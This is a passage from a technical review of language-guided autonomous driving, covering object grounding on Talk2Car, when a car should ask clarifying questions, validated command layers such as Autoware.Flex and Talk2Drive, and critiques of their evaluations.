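A single score for the whole sentence does little to distinguish two grey cars. Newer models compare each word with each part of the image, so "grey" and "bus stop" can be matched to different regions. *Think Before You Drive* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called ThinkDeeper, which also estimates the distance to everything in the scene and predicts how the scene will develop before choosing an object. On the researchers' own test data, it found the right object 77.3% of the time. Without the distance estimates this fell to 72.3%, and without the predictions to 68.3%.

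The last step gets less attention than the others. *Grounding Linguistic Commands to Navigable Regions* (2021) argued that a box around an object isn't much use for planning a path, and relabelled the Talk2Car images with the areas of road the car should drive to.

### From Talk2Car to current results

Talk2Car was the first dataset of its kind for self-driving cars. Deruyttere and colleagues paid people to watch 20-second videos of driving in Boston and Singapore, pick an object, and write a command that referred to it. This produced 11,959 commands. The average image contained about four objects of the same type as the one the command referred to, so recognising the word "car" wasn't enough to identify the right car.

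The standard score counts an answer as correct if the *intersection over union* of the predicted and true boxes exceeds 0.5. This is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

| System | Score on Talk2Car |
|---|---|
| Random choice of region (2019) | 2.1% |
| Best of the models that Deruyttere and colleagues tested (2019) | 50.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B, a general vision-language model | 42.3% |
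| Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model | 56.2% |
| MiniGPT-v2, a general vision-language model | 61.2% |
| ThinkDeeper (2025) | 76.6% |

The general models that Liao and colleagues tested against ThinkDeeper are fairly small open models and don't include the largest commercial ones. ThinkDeeper is also fast, taking 39 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, so this stage needn't add much to the delay.

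Models have improved since 2019, but a score of 76.6% is weaker evidence that they can follow instructions than it seems, partly because software can score well without understanding much. One of the 2019 models scored 38.7% with the commands and 40.4% when the researchers blanked them out. It had apparently learned which parts of a street scene people tend to mention. Another model dropped from 35.3% to 21.7% without the commands, so it was using the words. When the researchers supplied perfect boxes, a program that picked a random object of the type named in the command scored 54%, more than any of the real models had scored with their own boxes.

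The overlap rule is also too loose for parking. Two boxes of equal size still score 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, which is 1.5 metres for a 4.5-metre car seen side-on. A box that far off can show which car the passenger meant, but it isn't a safe guide for stopping behind that car.

ThinkDeeper scored 75.3% on 185 ambiguous commands, nearly as high as on ordinary ones. But each command had one correct answer, so a model gets credit for guessing correctly and none for recognizing when it would be better to ask. Talk2Car has the same limitation because it allows one object per command and includes no dialogue.

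The dataset in *Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) includes phrases that match several objects and phrases that match none, which most earlier tests left out. If a passenger says "behind the grey car" after the grey car has driven off, the phrase matches nothing, and a model that always picks an object will pick the wrong one.

*Talk2Sensors* (Guan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds laser scanning and radar to the camera images, so a description can mention distance and speed. A camera alone can't pick out a pedestrian "approximately 30 meters away moving at roughly 2 m/s". The model scored 53.1% on a separate camera-only test where it had to place a three-dimensional box around the object, which is harder than drawing one on a flat image.

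Guan and colleagues told their annotators not to use ambiguous wording, and three experts rejected any description that was still unclear. This makes the data good for comparing sensors, but it also makes the descriptions, which average 20 words, quite unlike a spoken instruction such as "pull in behind that one".

### When a question is worth asking

If the car isn't sure, it can ask. A question costs the passenger time and attention, so the car should ask when

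*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that its best guess is wrong, *L* is the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and *c* is the cost of the question.

Suppose a passenger says "take the right by the church", and there are right turns just before and just after the church. The software estimates an 80% chance that the passenger means the first turn and a 20% chance that they mean the second. A wrong turn leads into a one-way system and adds 240 seconds to the trip, while asking and getting an answer adds 5. If the car takes the first turn without asking, the expected delay is 0.2 × 240 = 48 seconds, so it should ask. It should turn without asking only if the chance of a mistake is below 5/240, or about 2%.

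The same uncertainty can justify different behaviour when less is at stake. Suppose the passenger says "make it a bit warmer" and a wrong guess wastes 10 seconds on readjusting the temperature. With a 20% chance of guessing wrong, the expected loss is only 2 seconds, so the car should act without asking.

These sums cover inconvenience. An instruction that could injure somebody needs stricter treatment than a comparison of seconds.

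The rule above is a simple case of what decision theorists call the *value of information*. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the general version to LLMs. The model lists the things the user might mean and gives each a probability. It then calculates the expected value *V* of the best action it could take now. For each possible question, it predicts the likely answers and calculates the average value *V*′ of the best action after each one. It asks the question with the highest *V*′ − *V* − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for asking, or asks nothing if none is positive. In the church example, *V* is −48 seconds, a perfect answer makes *V*′ zero, and *c* is 5 seconds, so asking saves 43 seconds on balance.

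The general version also allows for misunderstood replies. If the car misunderstands 5% of replies, asking loses 5 + 0.05 × 240 = 17 seconds on average, still much less than 48. If it misunderstands 20%, which could easily happen in a noisy cabin, the question is worthless because following the reply is no more reliable than following the original guess.

The usual alternative is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level. Dong and colleagues found that their method did at least as well as the best fixed level in 18 of 20 conditions, without being tuned for each task. The tasks were guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, where the user can take as long as they like to reply.

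People seem to follow a rough version of the rule. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 120 people read short scenarios, such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask a question. The rating rose by about 20 points when there were two possibilities instead of one, and a third made no further difference. It rose by only about 4 points when a mistake would be more serious, as with breaking down the wrong door. So a car that copied people's habits might pay too little attention to how serious a mistake would be.

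Some designs ask for confirmation without first working out whether it is needed. The taxi assistant in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* asks every time, even when the passenger has said "stop". If confirmation takes 5 seconds at 50 km/h, the car travels 69 metres before it starts to slow down.

### When the turning comes before the reply

A question only helps if the answer arrives in time. At 50 km/h, the passenger has to start saying "turn right here" about 74 metres before the corner, even if the car asks nothing. A five-second exchange adds another 69 metres, so the passenger would have to start about 143 metres ahead. If they start later, the car reaches the point where it must brake for the corner before it has the answer.

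It then has to do something by default, and the default can matter more than the question. Here are the possibilities for the church example:

| What the car does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Takes the first turn without asking | 0.2 × 240 = 48 s |
| Asks, and hears the reply in time | 5 s |
| Asks, but takes the first turn before the reply | 5 + 0.2 × 240 = 53 s |
| Asks, but passes the first turn before the reply | 5 + 0.8 × 240 = 197 s |
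| The same, but the car can easily get back to the first street | 5 + 0.8 × 30 = 29 s |

If the reply will come too late to help and either mistake would add 240 seconds, the car should take the first turn without asking. Asking would add 5 seconds for no benefit. Driving past the turn while waiting for a reply is by far the worst choice, although it feels cautious, because the passenger probably wanted the first turn.

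The last row assumes that the second street also leads back to the first, so a passenger who wanted the first turn loses only 30 seconds once the car has the answer. Driving on and asking is then better than guessing. The uncertainty is the same as before, and only the time needed to undo the default has changed. A car with a map can estimate that time before deciding whether to ask.

If the traffic behind permits, the car can also slow down to allow more time for the exchange. At 30 km/h, it covers 42 metres during the exchange instead of 69, and needs less distance to brake. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that a software agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. Similarly, a car can move into the right-hand lane while it waits, since that lane suits both turns.

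Carrying on as before is a common default, but it isn't always neutral. Qu and colleagues' system holds a command for clarification if it estimates a 20% to 80% chance that the command is unsafe. In their simulation, nobody answered, and the car didn't carry out commands on hold. That makes sense for "stay glued to the bumper of the car ahead". But if the car is already pulling over when the passenger says "Not here, drop me past the lights", and it puts that command on hold, it will stop where the passenger asked it not to.

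### Conformal prediction

The rule for asking depends on knowing the chance of a mistake, but LLMs can report high confidence in wrong answers. If a model reports 98% confidence but is right only 85% of the time, the car in the church example will turn when it should have asked first.

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that doesn't take the model's confidence at face value. It checks the confidence against examples with known answers, and uses the result to decide which options are still plausible. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should ask a person. Applied to a car, their method would work like this:

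1. **Write down the options.** Given the instruction and a description of the scene, an LLM lists up to four possible actions. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. **Score them.** The LLM answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right, and the software reads off the probability it gives to each letter.
3. **Collect a calibration set.** People label the correct action in, say, 400 example situations. For each example, the software records 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action. A high number means the model was badly wrong.
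4. **Set the threshold.** Suppose the designers want the correct action to survive at least 85% of the time. They sort the 400 numbers from low to high and take number 341, which is 0.85 × 401 rounded up. If that number is 0.88, the car will keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.88 = 0.12.
5. **Act or ask.** For a new instruction, the car discards the options below the threshold. If one is left, it acts. If more than one is left, it asks the passenger to choose.

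Both turns by the church meet this threshold, at 80% and 20%, so the car asks. If number 341 had been 0.70, the threshold would be 0.30, and the car would take the first turn without asking. The model's confidence is the same in both cases, but it was less reliable on the calibration examples in the first.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so there is at least an 85% chance that it falls at or below number 341. In that case the correct action is among those the car keeps. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, in which case the car just asks more often. GPT-3.5, for example, was biased towards answers D and E. It still met the target, but asked for help in 86% of cases, against 67% for a better model. (Strictly, a particular set of 400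 examples could be unlucky. Ren and colleagues made the threshold slightly stricter to allow for this.)

In a test with deliberately ambiguous requests, a kitchen robot chose the right action 62% of the time without help. When it could ask for help and had a target of 85%, it chose correctly 87% of the time, but it asked a question in two-thirds of the trials. A taxi that asked this often would be infuriating, though most real requests are probably clearer than these. The robot also completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes chose the right action and then failed to carry it out. The guarantee of reaching the target covers the choice between options, and it assumes that the robot has perceived the objects correctly, that the person answers truthfully, and that the robot can carry out the action it chooses.

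The guarantee is also an average over all situations. Suppose 95% of trips take place by day and 5% on rainy nights. A car that chose correctly 89% of the time by day and only 9% of the time on rainy nights would still meet an 85% target.

The most important assumption is that new situations come from the same source as the calibration examples, and road conditions can break it. Designers might calibrate a car with written commands in a sunny city, and passengers might then use it in fog, around roadworks, or in a city where people give directions differently. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that the guarantees "collapse" when this happens. They propose a more cautious version that allows for some change, and have tested it in simulation. A car company could also calibrate separately for night, rain and each new city, but it can't collect examples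 of conditions it hasn't thought of.

*SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) applies the method to driving. One LLM proposes several paths, a second chooses between them, and conformal prediction removes the implausible ones. If the remaining paths are nearly the same, the car takes the one with the lowest predicted risk of collision. If they differ a lot, it hands control to a human. Comparing the paths is a useful addition because it avoids asking a passenger to choose between two stopping places half a metre apart. But the handover needs somebody who is ready to drive, and a taxi may not have one. Conformal prediction guarantees only that a safe path is probably among those left. Whether the car then picks it depends on the comparison and the collision forecast.

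Longer requests, such as "turn right, then stop after the bridge", need one more adjustment because each step adds a chance of error. Ren and colleagues score the whole sequence by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later method for robots, also calibrates on the worst step.

Dong and colleagues object that methods based on uncertainty alone ignore what is at stake. The objection is fair, since conformal prediction treats a wrong turn and a wrong cabin temperature alike. But their own method relies on the probabilities that the LLM reports. The two ideas fit together quite well, because designers can use the stakes to set the target and conformal prediction to check the model against it. For the church, a target of 98% would match the 2% limit worked out earlier, and 400 examples are enough for that. For one mistake in a thousand, the designers would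 need at least 999 examples, because with fewer the method can't rule out any option.

### Choosing the question

*Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) recounts that robotics researchers first worked on whether a robot could ask for clarification at all, and then on what it should ask and when. Models don't ask reliably unless made to. *CLARA* (2026) found that vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they have understood a vague command, and that targeted questions brought the results closer to what users wanted, though its tests didn't involve robots working in the real world. *LoCar* (2026), an evaluation of in-vehicle assistants, includes conversations where the request is unclear and the assistant should ask a follow-up question.

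A good question is short and easy to answer. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the robot's software prompts a language model to write one concise question that presents the available options. In the church example, that would be "Before or after the church?" An open question such as "Which turn do you mean?" takes longer to answer and gives the speech recogniser more chances to make a mistake.

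The question that would narrow the options fastest may not be the best one if it is hard to answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, argue that hard questions lead to wrong or hesitant answers, and then to more questions, so their robot also chooses questions by how easily a person can answer them. If two cars are different shades of grey, "the one by the bus stop?" is safer than "the lighter one?" because a passenger looking through a tinted window may not see a difference that is perfectly clear in the software's measurements.

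A car can sometimes work out what the speaker means by looking again. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* describes a robot that can gather new views of the scene before it decides what to ask. A car gets new views anyway as it drives. Suppose it is told to stop behind the grey car and sees two. In two seconds at 50 km/h, it moves 28 metres closer. That may be enough to see that one of them is pulling out, but it may also leave too little room to stop behind the other.

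## Translating speech into commands and settings the driving software can check

A driving system accepts inputs only in fixed formats, such as a destination, a speed limit or a new value for one of its settings, so the language model has to turn the passenger's request into one of these. This step is also a good place for a validation layer to catch mistakes.

A fixed form also helps the car do what the passenger wanted. Qu and colleagues' system converts each request into a short standard description, such as "assertive: drive somewhat faster than traffic", before making driving decisions. In ten simulated scenes, the car did what the passenger wanted in 90% of trials. When the researchers gave the decision model only the original sentence, the figure fell to 65%, mainly because the car failed more often on reworded requests and requests in Chinese.

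### "Take the next left turn"

In Seegert and colleagues' main example, a passenger says "I want to take the next left turn to avoid the traffic." Their Munich system handles it like this:

1. The system sends the recording to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite along with the car's status. In the example, the car is driving itself at 65.8 km/h, its speed limit is 110 km/h, and the destination is 1.36 km away.
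2. It adds a standing text that tells the model what its job is, describes the command format, and gives examples of instructions with the right commands.
3. The model returns a command made up of a category, an action and any values the action needs. To cap the speed at 90 km/h, for instance, the category is CONFIG, the action is SET_PARAM and the value is max_vel = 90.0. The left turn belongs to the cooperation category, and its action asks for a turn at the next junction.
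4. The validation layer looks up the action in a mapping that the researchers wrote by hand. The mapping links each permitted action to an operation in Autoware and limits the values it can take. If the action isn't there, or a value is out of range, the command goes no further.
5. If the command passes, the validation layer sends it to Autoware, which plans the turn and makes it only if its own safety checks allow.
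6. Autoware returns a success or a failure. The language model receives this result with the original request and writes a reply, such as "I am turning left at the next intersection", which a speech synthesiser reads out.

The mapping is an important protection because if the model invents an action, or a passenger gets it to produce a dangerous one, nothing happens unless the mapping has an entry for that action. But somebody has to write an entry for everything passengers might reasonably want. "Drop me past the lights", for example, only works if there is an action for moving the stopping point.

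Waiting for Autoware's answer before replying is also sensible. If the model wrote its reply in step 3, it would announce the turn even when Autoware had refused it. But "success" seems to mean only that Autoware accepted the command, because executing a command took 5.7 milliseconds on average in the simulated drives, which is too short for a car to make a turn. The passenger could therefore hear that the car is turning left even if a lorry then blocks the side street.

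### How often the command was right

The Munich researchers wrote 200 instructions, spread roughly evenly over their five categories of request and a sixth for things the system can't do. A speech synthesiser read them out. The researchers then compared the model's commands with the correct ones, and repeated the test with parts of the input missing:

| What the model received | Correct commands |
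|---|---|
| Everything | 97.0% |
| No vehicle status | 96.0% |
| No examples | 73.0% |
| Neither | 66.3% |

Leaving out the examples added by far the most mistakes. The model still had a description of the format, so many of these mistakes were probably about the researchers' conventions, such as which category a request belongs to. The vehicle's status hardly mattered, but only because few test instructions depended on it. An instruction like "Go 10 km/h faster" would depend on it, because the software needs the current speed to work out the new one.

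With everything in place, the model got 194 of 200 instructions right, an error rate of 3% (95% confidence interval about 1.4% to 6.4%). At 3%, a passenger who gives five instructions during a trip has a 14% chance that at least one produces the wrong command. Across the confidence interval, that chance ranges from 7% to 28%.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. It applies to real passengers only if they talk like the test set, in which the people who designed the commands wrote the sentences and a synthesiser spoke them. Real passengers are likely to be harder to understand.

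In one of the six errors, the model chose the wrong setting, confusing sideways acceleration with forward acceleration. A passenger who wants gentler cornering could then get gentler forward acceleration instead. The other five errors had the wrong category or action. These are harder to catch because the result can be a valid command that passes every check on its values.

To test the driving, the researchers ran one scripted trip 30 times in Autoware's planning simulator. The trip included six instructions: start driving, go because the light is green (the simulated light was red), report the speed, go straight on where the route turned left, slow to 30 km/h, and stop. The fourth instruction changed the route, and Autoware replanned the trip to follow it.

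The system completed 29 of the 30 runs, which shows that its performance is repeatable. The runs reveal little about how it would handle an instruction beyond the six tested, or a junction where a cyclist is in the way. The researchers have also installed the system in their research car, where it has carried out only basic commands.

### Autoware.Flex

Song, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Autoware.Flex*, had already connected an LLM to Autoware using commands that name parts of the software instead of things a passenger might want. Each command specifies a module, a program within that module, a setting and a new value. When a passenger says "Keep a larger distance from him" about a pedestrian, the command selects the planning module, then the program that controls speed around obstacles, and sets stop_margin to 3.0 metres.

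The LLM first decides whether a sentence is about driving, and was right for 99% of 200 test sentences, 30 of which were not about driving. It then looks up similar entries in a collection of driving situations and their commands, and writes a new command. The whole command was correct in 87% of cases. Replacing this collection with the Autoware manual lowered that figure to 32%.

Half of the 26 errors had the right setting but the wrong value. Seegert and colleagues suggest their system did better because its commands are simpler. This is plausible, since their model doesn't have to know how Autoware is built. But the two teams used different language models and test sentences, so the ten-point gap doesn't prove it.

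Autoware.Flex is more careful about *when* it carries out a command. Every command needs a matching rule, which sets conditions for whether the car is moving, how fast it is going and what it has detected. One of the researchers' examples forbids lane changes above 70 km/h. They worked out the rules by trying commands in a simulator and watching what the car did. When a passenger gives an instruction, the software follows this procedure:

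1. It looks for the rule that matches the command. If there is none, it ignores the command.
2. It compares the rule's conditions with the current state of the car. If they don't hold, it keeps checking for ten seconds and then drops the command.
3. Once the conditions hold, it saves the old setting and applies the new one.
4. When a timer set by the rule runs out, it restores the old setting.

The ten-second expiry time is the same for every instruction, though the researchers say it could be tuned. At 50 km/h, the car covers 139 metres in that time.

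The timer in the last step limits how long an instruction stays in force. In one simulated test, a passenger looking for a building asked the car to keep to the left-hand lane. The car did so until the timer ran out, then went back to choosing its own lanes. The time limit is even more important for an instruction such as "The traffic light seems broken, ignore it," because a passenger who says that about one light doesn't want the car to ignore lights for the rest of the trip.

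The researchers tested the broken light in simulation too, with three different wordings. Each time, the LLM produced a command that switched off the traffic-light classifier, and the car crossed the junction. Unmodified Autoware stayed at the red light. The rule required the car to be stationary and to have detected a traffic light. Both conditions also hold when a car is stopped at a working red light, so the rule would not prevent an impatient passenger from having the classifier switched off there.

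Song and colleagues then tried three instructions on a real prototype vehicle in a car park:

| Instruction | What the car did | When the rule allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep a larger distance from him" | Stopped about 3 metres from a pedestrian instead of 1 | Below 18 km/h, obstacle detected |
| "Use the opposite lane to avoid it" | Drove round a traffic cone | Below 18 km/h, obstacle detected |
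| "Stop for a longer time" | Waited longer in front of a cone | Stationary, obstacle detected |

All three worked. This is better evidence than a simulation because the sentence changed how a real vehicle behaved around a person and a cone. It is limited evidence about ordinary roads, where the car would be going faster than these rules allow. The rule for using the opposite lane has no condition about oncoming traffic. The passenger was confident the lane was clear, and Autoware's planner was responsible for any further check.

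### Turning a preference into numbers

The software must turn a request like "Could you drive more conservatively?" into numbers, even though it has no single right answer, unlike "Take the next left turn." Target speed is the obvious setting to change, but others affect how the ride feels just as much.

One is the *look-ahead distance*. In a method called *pure pursuit*, the steering controller picks a point on the planned path some way in front of the car and steers along an arc towards it. If the point is *L* metres away and *y* metres to one side, the sideways acceleration at speed *v* is

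*a* = 2*yv*² / *L*²

Suppose a car at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) has drifted half a metre from its path. With a look-ahead distance of 12 metres, it steers back with a fairly gentle sideways acceleration of about 0.9 m/s². Halving the distance to 6 metres quadruples the acceleration to about 3.4 m/s², enough to push a passenger against the door. A longer distance gives a calmer ride, but if it is too long, the car cuts corners. A bad value can put the car in the wrong lane, so the setting affects safety as well as comfort.

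Another group of numbers determines how hard the car accelerates. A *PID controller* compares the speed the car should have with the speed it has, and calls the difference the error, *e*. It then sets the acceleration to

*a* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ × (the sum of *e* over time) + *K*_d × (the rate at which *e* is changing)

*K*ₚ sets how strongly the controller reacts to the current error. *K*ᵢ corrects an error that persists, for example on a hill, and *K*_d damps the response so that the car doesn't overshoot. If the car is doing 30 km/h and should be doing 50, the error is 5.6 m/s. With *K*ₚ at 0.2, the first term gives an acceleration of 1.1 m/s², a relaxed start, and raising *K*ₚ to 0.4 doubles that to 2.2 m/s², which is rather brisk.

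A passenger can't be expected to choose such numbers, and that is the argument for letting a language model do it.

### Talk2Drive on a test track

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to adjust the driving settings of a real Lexus. Their system, Talk2Drive, gives GPT-4 a transcript of the spoken request, the weather, the speed limit, the traffic and a record of earlier requests. GPT-4 then writes a short program for the driving software, Autoware. One example sets the speed to 40 km/h and the look-ahead distance to 12 metres.

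The software rejects a program if its format is wrong or its target speed is above the limit. According to Cui and colleagues, it also blocks a move left when the car is already in the leftmost lane. Autoware does the steering and braking.

Seven people with an average age of 27 tried the system. They drove on a three-lane highway and at an intersection on a closed test site, and in a stadium car park. Somebody always sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The participants used their own words, and the researchers sorted the requests by how direct they were. "Drive as fast as you can" is direct, "You are driving too conservatively" is a strong hint, and "I feel a bit motion-sick right now" is a mild one.

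For comparison, participants also rode with a simpler system that reacted to keywords such as "accelerate" and "left". They didn't know which system was driving. The table shows the share of trips on which somebody took over:

| Road and type of request | Keyword system | Talk2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, direct | 33% | 7% |
| Highway, strong hint | 63% | 20% |
| Highway, mild hint | 77% | 31% |
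| Intersection, direct | 33% | 11% |
| Intersection, strong hint | 71% | 29% |
| Intersection, mild hint | 48% | 21% |
| Car park, direct | 7% | 0% |
| Car park, strong hint | 20% | 0% |
| Car park, mild hint | 67% | 24% |

Talk2Drive had a lower takeover rate than the keyword system in all nine rows. The researchers didn't publish the number of trips, so readers can't tell which differences could be due to chance. A keyword system is also bound to struggle with hints, since "I feel a bit motion-sick" contains none of the example keywords. Direct requests are a fairer comparison, and Talk2Drive had lower takeover rates there too. But after a mild hint on the highway, people still took over on nearly a third of its trips.

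The York results for the open-source version are less favorable. Feakins and colleagues compared the driving scripts their four LLMs chose with those that simple keyword rules chose. The models agreed with the rules 57% to 70% of the time. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a model may disagree with a rule because it understood the sentence better.

Some of the agreement is worrying, though. For "Please speed up" on a highway, the keyword rules and all four LLMs chose a lane change to the left. That may make sense behind a slow lorry, but the passenger asked for more speed, and a lane change needs a gap in the next lane. For "The front vehicle is weird", three of the four models chose a lane change to the right.

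### A model that runs in the car

The Purdue group's next system replaced GPT-4 with a model of about nine billion parameters that fits on a computer in the car. It uses a camera image as well as the spoken request. Cui and colleagues had the model set six numbers. Three were the *K* values of the speed controller. The other three were weights in a steering controller, which predicts where the car will go and chooses the steering with the lowest total penalty. These weights determine how heavily the controller penalises straying from the path, pointing in the wrong direction, and large control inputs.

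Seven people aged 23 to 30 tested it on a closed track. The car accelerated to 50 km/h behind another vehicle, overtook it at 50 km/h, and turned left at 30 km/h. Each participant was supposed to give at least five instructions for each manoeuvre. They made every trip twice, once with the model and once with the controllers' default settings, without knowing which was which.

The researchers reported only percentages, but the counts are fairly easy to recover. The smallest whole numbers that fit are these:

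| Type of instruction | Takeovers with the model | Takeovers with default settings | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 of 36 (5.56%) | 7 of 36 (19.44%) | 0.15 |
| Moderately direct | 2 of 33 (6.06%) | 4 of 33 (12.12%) | 0.67 |
| Indirect | 3 of 36 (8.33%) | 13 of 36 (36.11%) | 0.009 |

They add up to 105 trips with each system, which is seven people times three manoeuvres times five instructions. Larger multiples would also fit if people gave more instructions, but 105 is probably right.

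The last column gives the probability, from *Fisher's exact test*, of a difference at least this large if both systems were equally likely to provoke a takeover. Only the result for indirect instructions is hard to explain by chance. The 50% reduction for moderately direct instructions is a difference of only two takeovers. Over all 105 trips, there were 7 takeovers with the model and 24 without it, and the probability of a difference at least that large by chance is about 0.002.

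Fisher's test assumes the trips are independent, but each instruction was tried with both systems. A paired test requires the number of instructions that led to a takeover with both, which can't be calculated from the percentages. But the conclusion is the same whatever that number is, because the paired test gives a probability of at most 0.02 for indirect instructions, at least 0.06 for direct ones and at least 0.5 for moderately direct ones.

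A bigger worry is the sample of only seven people. One or two nervous riders could account for many of the 13 takeovers, and neither test allows for that.

The comparison was also generous to the model. The default settings didn't respond to the instruction at all, so it isn't surprising that people were less happy with them. Two buttons marked "faster" and "gentler" might have handled the direct requests just as well. The takeover rate with the default settings ranged from 12% to 36%, even though the settings were the same whatever people said. Some of that variation must be chance, or a difference in what people expected.

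### Do takeovers measure comfort or safety?

Takeovers mostly measure whether people were satisfied. In the Talk2Drive experiments, Cui and colleagues recorded a takeover when somebody found the system "unsatisfactory". In one test, this depended only on whether the person liked the speed the car had chosen. A passenger in a hurry who gets a fast ride has no reason to take over, even if the car is following the one in front too closely.

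The driving measurements support this reading. *Time to collision*, a common measure of safety, is the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their current speeds. In a separate set of drives, Cui and colleagues measured 2.15 seconds during lane changes with the on-board model and 2.44 seconds with the default settings. The two were practically the same during acceleration. The on-board model, which people took over from less often, left a slightly smaller margin when changing lanes, but it was still above the 1.5 seconds that the researchers regard as the minimum.

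With Talk2Drive, the margin sometimes fell below that minimum. When the car went through the intersection without giving way, the time to collision averaged 0.94 seconds. Human drivers who did the same averaged 1.14 seconds, which is also too short. Talk2Drive still got a higher overall driving score than the humans (59.9 against 56.0), because smoothness also counts toward the score.

The on-board model also didn't react reliably to the weather. The researchers checked how often it chose more cautious settings in rain, fog, snow or darkness than in sunshine. It did so in 61% of cases when accelerating, 72% when changing lanes and 68% when turning left, compared with 71%, 89% and 85% for GPT-4o. In about a third of cases, the smaller model's settings were no more cautious in these conditions than in sunshine, and a passenger who likes brisk driving might not correct it before the car skids.

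To measure safety, researchers would need to record why each person took over and count the dangerous moments when nobody took over. The experiment with delayed driving plans recorded the reasons, with a rater who didn't know which controller was running.

### Remembering what people like

Talk2Drive saves each request, the program GPT-4 wrote for it, and the passenger's comments after the trip, so that regular passengers don't have to keep explaining what they mean by phrases like "a bit faster". In one example, a passenger on the way to urgent care found the ride "A little bit too fast", and GPT-4 sees this comment the next time that passenger makes a request.

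Cui and colleagues tested the memory with three drivers in the car park. Takeovers fell from 14% to 7% of trips for the first driver, from 23% to 8% for the second, and from 29% to 18% for the third.

The on-board model is too small to make good use of a long history, so it retrieves only the few past instructions most similar to the new one. Three people tested this as well. They took over on 44.4% of trips with the default settings, 24.4% with the model alone and 6.7% with the model and its memory, which is consistent with 20, 11 and 3 of 45 trips. Fisher's test comparing the model with and without memory gives p ≈ 0.04, which is encouraging but weak evidence with only three people.

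The same default settings led to takeovers on 44% of trips in this test and 23% in the main one, so the takeover rate depends heavily on who is in the car.

The memory could also bring back a preference at the wrong moment, because the on-board system searches for similar instructions rather than similar conditions. If someone said "hurry up" on a sunny afternoon and was pleased with the result, the same words on an icy night will retrieve that afternoon's settings. The stored record includes a description of the scene, so the model could detect the difference, but its past results in bad weather give little confidence that it would.

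### Choosing from ready-made styles

A more cautious design lets the language model choose only among sets of numbers that engineers have already tested. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for Apollo, another open-source driving system.

Researchers simulated 465 lane changes with different planner settings and threw out 40 that went wrong. An algorithm sorted the other 425 into three groups by how long the lane change took and how sharply the car moved. They called these groups aggressive, normal and conservative, and picked three sets of settings from each to represent different strengths of the style.

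On a simulated Austrian motorway, the average lane change took 2.5 to 3.7 seconds in the aggressive style, 3.8 to 4.4 in the normal style and 5.2 to 6.2 in the conservative style. A passenger would probably notice the difference between the aggressive and conservative styles.

However, the levels within the aggressive style were in the wrong order. Level 3 should be the most aggressive, but its lane changes took 3.7 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for level 1, so turning up the aggression would make the car drive more gently. Swapping the labels would easily fix this, but checking each setting individually wouldn't reveal the error, because every setting is within its permitted range.

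The language model chooses one of the three styles. The researchers tested seven fairly small open models on sets of 80 commands. When the command stated the style openly, the models were right 93.6% of the time on average. When it only implied the style, for example by mentioning urgency or comfort, they were right 71.8% of the time. These figures rose to 97.0% and 82.0% when the prompt included the three most similar examples from a collection. Adding examples also helped in Munich, where the improvement was larger.

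Other language models wrote the example commands in the collection and labelled them with a style, and people reviewed only the doubtful cases, so the examples may differ from what real passengers would say. No passengers have tried the system yet, but the researchers plan to test it with people.

Even with examples, the models picked the wrong style for almost one in five indirect requests. But because the styles are ready-made, the car still makes a lane change that engineers have at least seen in simulation. With Talk2Drive, a misunderstanding could produce a combination of speed and look-ahead distance that nobody has tried.

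A few fixed options can't express everything people ask for. For instance, the three-option taxi assistant in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* can't carry out "keep this speed, but brake more gently". Finer scales don't always help. Qu and colleagues gave their simulated car seven requests, from "Stop the car" to "Drive as fast as you possibly can", and the three requests for the highest speeds all produced about 94 km/h.

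## Driving models that take the instruction directly

Talk2Drive and the Munich system turn a passenger's sentence into a command that ordinary software can check before the car acts on it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can generate a path directly from the sentence and the camera images, without producing such a command first.

### From a sentence to a path

In *LMDrive* (2024), Shao, Hu and colleagues describe one of the first models of this kind. Given the instruction "Turn left at the next T-junction", it works like this:

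1. Four cameras and a laser scanner record the surroundings. A neural network that has learned to detect vehicles and traffic lights turns each set of readings into about 400 vectors.
2. A second network condenses these to four vectors. The language model has to process many moments of the drive at once, and 400 vectors for each would be too many.
3. The software splits the sentence into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of the same length.
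4. A language model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) processes the sentence and the recent drive together.
5. A small network turns the result into the car's next few positions, plus a yes-or-no flag for whether the car has completed the instruction.
6. Two PID controllers steer, accelerate and brake so that the car follows those positions.

The sequence of readings shows the model how the car has been moving. Some later models also receive the current speed as text.

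The model uses only vectors between the sentence and the positions. If the car turned at the wrong junction, an engineer looking for the mistake would find thousands of numbers and no line like "turn left at junction 2". The Munich system's list of permitted actions would not help, because the model produces no named action to check against it.

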